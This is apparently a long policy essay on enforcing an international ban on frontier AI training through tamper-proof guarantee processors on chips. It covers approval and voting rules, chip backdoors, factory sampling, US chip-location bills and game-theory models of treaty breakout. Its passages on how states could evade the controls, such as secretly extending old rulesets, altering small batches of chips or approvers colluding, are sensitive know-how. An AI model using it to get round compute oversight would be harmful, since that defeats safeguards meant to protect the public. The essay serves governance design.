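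A bigger difficulty for a ban meant to last decades is that the three bodies could not stop one forbidden training run without also stopping hospitals and banks that rely on AI. The soft pause makes selective enforcement impossible, so if a single country cheated, the three bodies would have to punish every country or none, and they would probably keep signing.

### Rules inside the chip

Aarne and Petrie's design could block forbidden work while letting other work continue. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small secure processor that handles all the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. The guarantee processor would enforce a set of rules, which could include a maximum size for training runs.

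Guarantee processors could add up the computing that many chips do on one model, which a FLOP allowance for each chip does not do. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, each processor would send a signed receipt with its results, stating how much computing had gone into them. The processors that used those results would add the receipts together and pass on the total. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a processor would refuse any operation that took a model's total above it, however many chips the run used. Designers would still have to make sure that the receipts did not count the same work twice, and that nobody could hide extra computing by passing it off as training data.

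A ruleset could treat every owner alike because the receipts measure the work. The guarantee processor would not need data on whether the chip belonged to a government, an army or a startup.

### How the rules change

In the basic version of a ruleset agreement, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign every change to the rules. The manufacturer would store their public keys in the guarantee processor during assembly. States outside this group could jointly act as one approver, which would give them a reason to join the agreement.

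Each update would carry an expiry date, perhaps three months away, and the chip would lock if its owner had not installed a new update by then. Without an expiry date, an owner who disliked a stricter rule could keep the old software. Aarne and Petrie suggest shorter lifetimes at first, such as one month, so that the approvers could correct mistakes quickly.

Three months would be a long time under an AI ban. If the approvers lowered the limit on training runs, one state could wait until the last day to install the change. In those 90 days, a site with 10,000 H100s could complete 77 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, if the old rules allowed them. States that had already installed the new rules could not do the same, because their chips could not go back to the old ones.

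Petrie and colleagues describe a way to shorten the delay. Besides the updates, each chip would need a regularly renewed license stating the oldest version of the rules still allowed. A chip with an older version would stop until its owner updated it. The license could be the same for every chip, and owners could deliver it without an internet connection, so secret military sites could use it too. The approvers could renew the license every day without rewriting the rules.

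### Extending old rules, openly and in secret

If all approvers must sign each update and every update expires, one approver can stop every chip in the world by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer approvers, such as a majority, renew the current rules. The chips could then keep running under those rules while the approvers argued about the next update.

Extensions create a new way to cheat. Suppose one signature is enough to extend a ruleset, and all the approvers agree on stricter rules after discovering a new danger. One approver could sign the new rules in public, then secretly sign an extension of the old ones and install it in some of its own data centers. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed, so they would keep allowing what every other chip now blocked.

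Requiring more signatures for an extension makes collusion harder but blackmail easier. If m of n approvers can extend the rules, then m of them can conspire to keep the old rules for themselves, and n − m + 1 of them can refuse every extension until the others give in. The two numbers always add up to n + 1. With three approvers and two signatures required, any two could do either.

Chips could also prove remotely which version of the rules they were using. But a cheating government could claim that the chips still using the old rules had gone missing.

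Aarne and Petrie's third remedy is to number the signatures. Each approver would keep its secret key inside its own guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or a date on everything it signed and keep a record. Suppose signature 41 approves the new rules for April to June. The processor would then not sign an extension of the old rules for the same months. If the approver had secretly signed the extension first, its signature on the new rules would be number 42, and the other approvers could ask what it had signed as number 41.

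Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. At a minimum, the approvers would have to watch one another create their keys inside these processors, because a government with a spare copy of its key could sign anything.

### Unanimity or voting

Requiring every approver's signature protects each of them from the others, but it lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules can be. Each extra approver also slows the process. Under a ban, a single approver could block lower limits even after improved training methods had made the existing ones too loose.

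The alternative is to let k of n votes change the rules, with some states holding more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could write a rule that sounds neutral but harms one country, for instance by slowing a type of chip used mainly by that country. The majority might do this over a political quarrel, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. States might still accept voting if none knew which of them would end up in the minority.

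As with licenses, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a change, not the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give. With seven votes and five required, a state would need three.

In the version by Petrie and colleagues, an update can also change who the approvers are and how many must sign. This solves a problem with Petrie's off-switch design, which fixes the keyholders in the circuit, but it makes voting more dangerous. If any three of five approvers could change the rules, three could sign an update that removed the other two and required all three signatures from then on. A unanimous system avoids this because no approver could be removed without its own signature.

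### A guaranteed minimum

A baseline ruleset is a simple set of rules that a chip falls back on when its current rules expire. Under the baseline, a chip could still run any computation as long as it belonged to a small enough cluster with a slow enough connection to the outside. Aarne and Petrie suggest setting the cluster size limit to match what malicious actors could obtain anyway, such as small groups of consumer chips. They compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because no majority of approvers could use the system to censor small models. The baseline could also permanently permit certain larger jobs, such as running a finished model that the approvers had once confirmed to be safe.

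This would make blackmail and voting less dangerous. An approver that refused to sign could no longer shut down a hospital's AI tools if the baseline covered them. A state that lost a vote could let its rules expire and operate under the baseline, although Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

An AI ban needs a baseline that rules out forbidden runs, and the MIRI draft's limit for undeclared clusters, 16 H100s, would be a reasonable choice. Each chip would have to verify how many other chips it was connected to and how fast those connections were. Aarne and Petrie think the baseline would be technically very challenging for early versions but that designers might add it later.

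### Ratchets and rules about future rules

The approvers could also bind themselves by limiting what later updates may contain. The easiest limit to build is a ratchet, which lets the rules become looser but never stricter. It needs almost no new technology, because designers could leave out the expiry dates. Chip owners would then install an update only if it allowed them something new, and they need not fear that later approvers would demand private data or shut them out.

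Aarne and Petrie imagine using a ratchet after a serious AI incident, when governments agree that the danger is real but not on how large it is. New chips would at first block all computing above a moderate limit, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned which work was safe. But the approvers could not force owners to install a correction if the original software failed to block something it should have.

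A ratchet that keeps a compute limit from ever falling is also a problem for a long ban, because the limit would need to fall as the compute needed for a given ability falls. If that compute fell by a factor of three every year, it would be about 59,000 times lower after ten years. A limit that could never fall would then have to start at about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 performs in less than five hours, to be as strict in the tenth year as a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is today. The ban would presumably slow this progress, but nobody could promise that the progress would stop.

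Other limits on future rules are harder to build. The original idea for guarantee processors included a promise that no update could ever make a chip report on its owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that this is probably infeasible, at least at first. Designers would need a formal language for writing rules, and would have to define in it exactly what counts as a backdoor or a report to the authorities. A bottom layer of software would then check each update against those definitions. This layer would have to be almost perfect from the start, because nobody could ever change it.

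Fairness between states would be harder still to define. A check could easily reject an update that named a country, but it would be hard to detect one that harmed a country by restricting the chips or models it used. Even if the check worked, the states with the power to make rules might not agree to limit themselves.

### Enforcing the rules or only verifying them

The same chips could support an agreement with no automatic enforcement. Guarantee processors would not block anything, but they would still produce receipts that a state could use to prove its chips had trained no forbidden model. If a state stopped providing proof, the others would retaliate, most likely by ceasing to observe the limits.

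Unlike a ruleset agreement, an agreement that only verifies compliance gives governments no new power over chip owners, who always know what they are proving and can refuse. It can also cover matters that a program cannot judge, since human experts can examine the evidence. But any party can leave overnight, with all its chips ready for an AI race. Under a ruleset agreement, a state that changed its mind would still own chips that blocked forbidden work, so smaller states would have some assurance about how powerful ones would behave.

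Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on rulesets. If one state cheats on a verification agreement, the others can respond immediately because nothing restrains their own chips, whereas under a ruleset agreement a state that had secretly disabled the rules would race against rivals whose chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where even a short violation could cause a catastrophe or bring decisive victory, but in 2025 they did not find it plausible that anyone could do this within hours, before verification caught it.

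Advocates of a ban have reason to consider blocking a forbidden run more important than proving it happened, since a large site could finish one in about a day. But a guarantee processor could not enforce everything in a ban, because it could add up FLOPs but could not tell whether a small experiment was part of the banned search for more efficient training methods. The most practical arrangement might be for chips to block the largest training runs and for inspectors to check everything else.

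*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also describes binding commitments, in which owners place their own chips under rules that others can check and that the owners cannot remove for a fixed time. The United States or China could use such commitments to restrain itself before any treaty existed, without giving another government any control over its chips.

### Equal rules with unequal effects

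A rule that treats all chips alike can still favor some states. Consider a soft pause among three countries with equally powerful chips. Country A has bought many new chips, country B has bought some, and country C has only chips made before the lock became compulsory.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Older chips without the lock | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
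| Computing power lost in a pause | 95% | 75% | 0% |

Country A has twenty times as much computing power as country C before the pause, and the same amount during it. Country C would therefore gain from a pause even if there were no danger, and could cause one by influencing just one of the three signing bodies. Country A would see this before signing the agreement, and would probably insist on dealing with the old chips first.

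Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records. Owners would then return some chips for refitting. They expect the census to find most chips because a few large companies own the vast majority, but they acknowledge that a government could pressure its companies to falsify the records.

A cap on training runs has the opposite bias. Every country faces the same limit, but a country with twenty times as many chips can do twenty times as many permitted runs and use twenty times as many copies of the finished models. Aarne and Petrie point out that such a country could use those models to develop better training methods and pull further ahead without breaking any rule. A limit on each country's total computing power would reduce this advantage and would need only careful tracking of chips. Another remedy would be to require the leading developers to share access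 to their models, which guarantee processors could make safer by letting another state use a model without being able to copy it.

Location rules can also be unequal. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that run only if they are close enough to an approved server, based on how quickly the server responds. The rule cannot single out a chip, but whoever owns the servers decides which regions have them.

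The largest inequality is between countries that make chips and countries that buy them. A state with its own factories could leave a ruleset agreement by making chips without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually, which would give other countries time to react. They note that no country can yet make the most advanced chips by itself, and suggest that governments could keep it that way by deliberately spreading the supply chain over several countries.

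A gradual exit would protect the balance of power better than it would protect a ban. A state might need many thousands of unrestricted chips to overtake its rivals, but about 1,000 would be enough for a forbidden training run, and that is a small order for a factory. The same order could supply a secret military program, which could bring back the exemption that Buterin wanted to rule out. The rules would bind the chipmaking states only if other parties could watch what their factories produced.

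## Building chips that rival states could both trust

A guarantee processor restrains an enforcer only if the enforcer cannot get around it. A state whose companies design or make the processor might keep a backdoor, a hidden way past its protections. Although the published rules would still be the same for everybody, the backdoor could let that state train forbidden models on its own chips while they kept producing receipts that looked correct, or let it stop a rival's chips.

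A state could also alter finished chips in its own data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this the smaller danger, because altering thousands of chips one by one would be too expensive even for a very capable state. A backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging would spread to a whole production run. Under an AI ban, though, a state could finish a forbidden training run in under four months with only about 100 altered chips as fast as the H100.

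### China's doubts about the H20

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits for China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. About two weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, and pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips. Neither reason was evidence of a flaw in the H20 itself. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator asked for supporting documents under China's data security and privacy laws.

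Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also opposes building kill switches into chips, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency (NSA) introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access made users distrust it. Nvidia's argument is stronger against secret controls held by one party than against a lock with a published design and several keyholders, although any part that can stop a chip gives attackers another target.

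Despite the denial, Chinese authorities had sent notices by August 12 discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Beijing may have acted partly to help Chinese chipmakers. Under a ban, a state that wanted to remove the controls from its chips could make the same accusation, and without an agreed way to test it, other states could not tell whether the fear was real or an excuse.

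### Unexplained numbers in an American standard

An unexplained design choice can cause distrust for decades even if it is harmless. In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which are equations that computers use to make and check digital signatures. Each curve came from a seed, an arbitrary number that a hash function turned into part of the equation. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining them. It could have tried one seed after another until it got a curve with a weakness that only it knew about, although it could not have started with a weak curve and worked backward to its seed.

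The usual story was that an NSA employee had made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported in October that the company's AI model had found that the agency actually used an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, described independently rewriting the procedure to check the claim.

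The discovery limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Valsorda generously assumed that it was free to choose any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates from that starting point. That gives

2 × 365 × 86,400 × 16 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁹ ≈ 2³⁰ choices.

Two cryptographers had described a way to plant a weakness, but it needed about 2⁷⁰ choices, roughly a trillion times as many. One remaining puzzle is that the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published.

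Most researchers already trusted the curves, but Valsorda thinks the speculation harmed confidence in sound cryptography. The suspicion was understandable, because the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. Both standards contained numbers that the agency had not explained, but only Dual_EC_DRBG was rigged. The designers of a guarantee processor could avoid such doubts by publishing the reason for every choice when they make it.

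### Open designs and joint designs

Governments could save time by adapting security components that companies already sell. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on such components, but they doubt that it would be good enough for long. Chip companies hurry to release products, which leaves less time for security testing, and buyers can't easily judge how secure the chips are. The security features are often tied closely to the rest of the manufacturer's system, so other companies could not easily copy them. Under a ban, a chip's owner is also one of the main suspects, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the protections in the H100 were meant for customers sharing a cloud computer and do not defend the chip against someone who has it in hand.

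An open-source design, which anyone may read and copy, would be easier to trust. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for small security processors, and seL4 is an open operating-system core. Such projects have little money, but governments could fund them. Each state's experts could then examine the design and ask for a justification of every choice. Publishing it would give away little, since the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know how it worked anyway.

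Very suspicious states might still reject a design they had not helped to make. Their remaining option would be to design the parts with their rivals from scratch. If one side proposed an odd feature and could not explain why it was better than the alternatives, the others could refuse it.

Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the tamper-resistant enclosure. Reviewers can check software and processor logic after they are designed, sometimes with a mathematical proof, but no such proof can show that a physical barrier will hold. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which is based on a workshop with hardware security researchers, lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

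### Duplicate processors and exchanged enclosures

Rivals that could not work together might each make their own version of the same part. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two guarantee processors, one designed and manufactured by each bloc to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor would not be enough to get forbidden work through. The part that compares the outputs would also need protection, perhaps from two nested enclosures, one made by each bloc. The duplication would raise the cost somewhat. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

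Requiring two processors' outputs to match would stop a rigged one from permitting a forbidden run, but not from blocking a lawful one. Each bloc would have a part inside the other's chips that could shut them down by disagreeing. One possible remedy is to use three processors from independent makers and require any two to agree, so that one rigged processor could neither permit a forbidden run nor stop a lawful one. The third maker would have to be independent of both blocs and able to build a processor that keeps up with an AI chip's data traffic. Engineers don't yet know how much even one guarantee processor would slow the chip.

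Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips. The United States would want the enclosures around Chinese chips to be strong, because a weak one would help China escape the ban. China would want strong enclosures around American chips for the same reason. If each bloc kept the other away from its chips, neither would have much chance to use a backdoor in the enclosures it built.

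This would not work for the guarantee processor itself, which decides what the chip may do. An American processor in a Chinese chip would probably be hard for China to evade, because the United States would want strict enforcement. But the United States could deliberately leave a flaw in, for example, the operating license mechanism, and use it to restrict Chinese chips in ways China had never accepted.

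Some enclosures would raise a milder version of the same problem. They permanently disable the chip when they detect an intrusion, so the owner would have to trust that a rival's enclosure wouldn't give false alarms. An enclosure that only shows signs of having been opened would be safer for the owner, but inspectors would have to visit and look at it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends this standard, which is close to the one nuclear inspectors use. Under it, a state might alter some of its chips, but it would leave evidence that somebody could find.

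### Watching the factory

A trusted design doesn't help if the factory makes a different chip. Inspectors of guarantee processors would therefore have to be on the production floor, unlike the American inspectors at Votkinsk, who watched what left the plant but had no right to enter it.

Aarne and Petrie want the factory's machines to make only the agreed design unless a representative of an international body authorizes another. Cameras would record the work, and each major bloc would keep someone on site. Managers would check employees for links to intelligence agencies. After manufacture, a randomly chosen center would test each batch, and the testers would not work for the manufacturer. The chips would travel in packaging that shows whether anybody has opened it. Outside researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack, and intelligence agencies would be invited to try to defeat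 the process, with rewards for success.

Testers would also examine a small random sample of finished devices in detail, perhaps 1 in 1,000. They would check how each one behaves and whether it disables itself when someone interferes with it, and they would photograph its circuits to compare them with the design. If a cheater slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the chance of at least one landing in the sample would be

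1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

(Aarne and Petrie give the right figure, but their footnote mislabels the formula as the chance of missing all the altered chips.) The table shows how the chance changes with batch size and the share of devices tested.

| Altered chips | 1 in 1,000 tested | 1 in 100 tested |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

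Testing 1 chip in 1,000 looks inadequate for an AI ban. A thousand H100s are enough for a forbidden run, and a cheater would have a 37 percent chance of getting that many altered chips past the sample. This figure assumes that testers recognize every altered chip they examine. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by photographing the circuits of only some sampled devices. If testers photographed one in ten of them, and only a photograph could reveal the alteration, the cheater's chance of escaping detection would rise to about 90 percent.

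Distributing the finished devices at random would make cheating harder. A state that bought a tenth of all chips and wanted 1,000 altered ones couldn't choose which chips it received, so it would have to alter about 10,000. Its chance of getting them all past the 1-in-1,000 sample would be about 1 in 22,000. This protection is weakest against the largest buyers. A state that bought half of all chips would need to alter only about 2,000, and would have a 14 percent chance of getting them all past the sample. The United States and China, the most likely enforcers, would probably be the largest buyers.

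Aarne and Petrie consider it extremely difficult to get past all these layers, even for a small number of chips. They also propose checks after delivery. Inspectors would examine randomly chosen devices for signs of tampering, and each device would record when it was off, so that its owner would have to explain the gaps. None of these measures would reveal a backdoor in the agreed design, because every chip would match that design, so the design review would have to catch it.

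### What engineers can build today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. Its author, Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, used the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Some methods appear in more than one category because their simple versions are closer to ready than their secure ones.

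| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | On-site inspection, coarse power monitoring, cloud companies' usage records, export controls |
| Near term: needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, a registry of chips |
| Needs research: plausible, but no working prototype | Compute counters built into chips, guarantee processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that several governments must sign, networking limits built into chips |

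Most of the methods that a treaty would need most are in the last two rows of the table. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to spread them widely enough. If they started now, they would finish between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would leave the few governments that could impose the controls today with less power to do so. O'Gara and colleagues argue for starting the research before governments have decided whether to use the results, because research begun after a crisis would take too long.

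Ansari also thinks the 40,000 transistors that Petrie allowed for each off-switch circuit would barely be enough once designers added the protections found in payment cards. Ansari suggests using the performance counters in existing chips for domestic regulation, where operators cooperate, and developing enclosed guarantee processors for agreements between rivals.

### The American location bills

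US Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By mid-November, it was one of three chip-security bills that Congress might add to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the defense bill's final text in December.

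The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The department could choose location signals, statements by companies, or audits of the sites where the chips are. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill's "periodic" audits, unlike random ones, would give smugglers time to move the chips.

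Location signals would time a chip's reply to a secure server, as Reuters explained when the lawmakers proposed the bill. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request cannot be more than 1,500 kilometers away. At best, this method identifies the country a chip is in. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

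In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Chinese regulator's suspicion about what Nvidia could build thus seems less far-fetched than the company's denials suggested, although being able to add tracking doesn't mean Nvidia has secretly done so.

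The Chip Security Act would not restrain the United States as an enforcer, because it covers only chips in other countries. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft does not require kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. But Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced chips. If Washington alone issued the licenses, it would have the power over foreign data centers that China's regulator warned about.

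Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports the objection that foreign governments may stop buying American chips that track them. O'Gara and colleagues see a possible benefit for buyers, because the United States might relax its export controls if it could verify how its chips were used. They admit that Washington would first need to be extremely confident in the technology. Buyers would need to be confident in it too, and one country's bill governing everyone else's chips is a poor way to persuade them.

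### Chips made before the controls

The world already has about 20 million advanced AI chips, and none of them contains a guarantee processor. If 15 percent of the remaining chips wore out each year and nobody replaced them with uncontrolled ones, about 4 million would still work after ten years.

After the census and refitting that Aarne and Petrie propose, inspectors would visit random samples of the registered chips that still lacked controls, to confirm that the registered owner still had each one and had not connected it to a large undeclared cluster. Registration costs little, so governments could apply it even to fairly weak chips and decide later whether these needed closer control. If inspections worked badly, governments could also lower the permitted size of uncontrolled clusters.

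The greatest danger would be the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced. If those were as fast as H100s, they could make up a thousand clusters of 1,000 chips, each large enough for a forbidden run.

Gaming chips are harder to register because ordinary people own them, but the best are not much worse at AI work than data center chips. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them. They note that big companies do not use gaming chips for large AI projects, and that anyone who bought a large share would attract attention. But O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought many gaming chips and connected them to train AI, against Nvidia's terms. A few hundred might complete a forbidden training run within months if their owner could connect them efficiently.

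Aarne and Petrie are not very worried about these uncontrolled chips because they expect the developers with the most computing power to stay ahead and use their better models to defend against whatever others build with less. An AI ban would remove that protection by stopping the leaders at a fixed limit. If training methods kept improving in secret, each uncontrolled chip would become more dangerous over time, and the permitted models would not improve enough to keep up.

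## When an enforcer breaks out, or enforcers collude

A party breaks out when it departs from the rules, openly or secretly, to gain a lead. The main deterrent is the response it expects from the other parties. If inspectors found a forbidden training run at an American or Chinese data center and every government accepted the evidence, the other parties would still have to respond themselves, because no court or police force has authority over either country. The deterrent disappears if the strongest enforcers agree to break the rules together.

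### How others could respond to a breakout

The MIRI draft expects parties to try trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before resorting to force. Most of these measures would be hard to use against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons and can veto Security Council action. Sanctions take months or years to hurt, while a site with 10,000 H100s can complete a forbidden training run in about a day.

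The others could also retaliate in kind, as the United States did when Russia suspended New START. Under an AI ban, this would mean resuming the development that the ban's supporters think could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

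*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that an agreement can work without trust if cheating is detectable and has consequences serious enough to make obeying the rational choice. Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who used to chair a risk group at the international body against money laundering, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as an unusual rise in computing or AI systems doing more AI research on their own, and on which work would stop when the signs appeared. They could also agree on penalties in advance, so that they wouldn't have to improvise during a crisis.

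### When cheating does not pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate how costly cheating must be. Two rival powers have an agreement, and each can keep it or defect. Once one side detects a defection, it defects too, and an unrestricted race follows. The agreement is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The 1 is the value of keeping the agreement, with the balance of power unchanged and the main risks avoided. The left side is what the first defector can expect to gain:

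- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, measured on the same scale.
- P(doom) is the probability that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the side that defects first goes on to win. It is close to 0.5 if the other side notices at once, and higher if the violation stays hidden.

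Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero, so they add nothing to the left side.

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1. A government would gain by cheating only if P(W|D), its chance of winning if it cheats, were above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, which is odds of almost three to one. Aarne and Petrie think that chips able to prove their own compliance would probably expose a violation too quickly for a cheater to have such odds.

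The value of 1.5 for winning is a compromise. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state that valued extra resources as much as those it already had would put winning at 2 to 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep its position would put it near 1. They base the 10 percent on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They chose a higher figure because a race without any agreement would be more dangerous. If the value of winning rises to 2, the limit falls from 0.74 to 0.56, and even a modest head start becomes tempting.

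If catastrophe is likely enough, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the formula shows that this happens when P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning. The paper mistakenly prints this threshold as 1/U(W). If U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 percent and the printed one is 67 percent. The mistake is more dangerous when U(W) is large. If U(W) is 3, the correct threshold is 67 percent and the printed one is 33 percent, so a reader could wrongly conclude that a 33 percent risk would deter any state.

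The table shows how the first defector's prospects change with its chance of winning, if winning is worth 1.5.

| First defector's chance of winning | Value of defecting if P(doom) is 10% | P(doom) needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | None |
| 70% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 80% | 1.08 | 17% |
| 90% | 1.22 | 26% |
| 100% | 1.35 | 33% |

The same calculation applies to joining an agreement. A state with an 80 percent chance of winning the race would gain slightly more by staying out (1.08) than by signing (1). Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer that state concessions to make up the difference.

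### What the model leaves out

In the model, losing to a rival is no better than extinction, though Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of zero, a defector would have less to fear, and the limit on its chance of winning would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

Another assumption in the model is that the betrayed side always joins the race. Suppose winning is worth 1.5, losing 0.5 and catastrophe 0, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent with one reckless competitor and 50 percent with two. If the betrayed side holds back and certainly loses, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If it races with a 30 percent chance of winning, its expected payoff is 0.5 × (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.40. It would do better to hold back, and a cheater who knew this would have little reason to fear that it would race. The governments that took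 the danger most seriously would be the least able to threaten a race, so they would need another kind of threat, such as sabotage.

The formula also simplifies by assuming that a state either cheats or doesn't, and that any detected violation ends the agreement. Real violations range from refusing one inspection to running a secret data center. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could survive a small violation if the offender accepted stricter inspections for a while, although the other states would wonder what else it was hiding. They also note that a state with a very large lead could use some of it to make its AI safer, which would lower P(doom) and make cheating more attractive than the formula implies.

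The formula has to hold for each government separately, using that government's own beliefs. If both sides thought a race had more than a one-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe, and winning was worth 1.5, neither would gain by cheating, whatever its chance of winning, and the ban would need little enforcement. But a government that put the risk at 1 percent and the prize at 2 would cheat even if its chance of winning was only slightly above 50 percent.

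A second model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes losing the race from losing control of the AI. Two states choose between racing and pausing. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and losing control is worth −C, where C can be much larger than 1. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while one that paused has none. Racing gives a state a better chance of winning against a rival that pauses.

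For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas give two thresholds. Each state prefers to pause, provided that the other does too, if

C ≥ (1 / 0.15) × (1 − e^−1.5) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6.

Each prefers to pause even while the other races if

C ≥ (0.85 / 0.15) × (e^1.5 − 1) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.9.

Both governments race below 1.6, and both pause above 8.9 without needing any assurance. Roussel and colleagues call the range in between a trust game, because a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable and each side does whatever it expects the other to do. Inspections would help most in this range, since each government wants to pause and only needs evidence that the other has.

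A mutual pause is hardest to sustain between equal rivals. If one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning, then under the same formulas a mutual pause is the only stable outcome once C exceeds about 3.6. The United States and China are close competitors, so their agreement would depend more on good verification. Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be less stable with more competitors. They warn that countries are not single decision-makers, since a government facing an election may prefer a short-term gain to the national interest.

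### One-sided escape from hardware rules

These models help compare an agreement that only verifies compliance with one that chips enforce automatically. Aarne and Petrie expect verification to keep the first defector's chance of winning near 50 percent, because it leaves the others free to respond at once. In their example, cheating would then be worth only 0.68. On-site inspectors would also help. AI Frontiers compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to taking off from a runway without the air traffic controller noticing.

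Aarne and Petrie point out that the risk of a sudden collapse may discourage cheating, because a more dangerous race raises the probability of an AI catastrophe.

A government's engineers might have to tamper with chips one at a time to escape the rules built into them, which would be slow. But Aarne and Petrie cannot rule out a software flaw that would let one state remove the restrictions on a very large number of chips at once while its rivals' chips stayed restricted. If this raised the state's chance of winning to 90 percent, cheating would be in its interest unless P(doom) was above 26 percent.

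The escaped state might also keep its rivals' chips locked. If every approver must sign a change to the rules, the escaped state could refuse to sign any change that freed those chips. Its rivals would then have to break their own locks, starting long after the cheater did. The approvers could prevent this by agreeing that the others can release everyone's chips without the signature of a state that has cheated. But a group of approvers could then invent an accusation to free their own chips, so an independent body outside the group's control would first have to confirm the violation.

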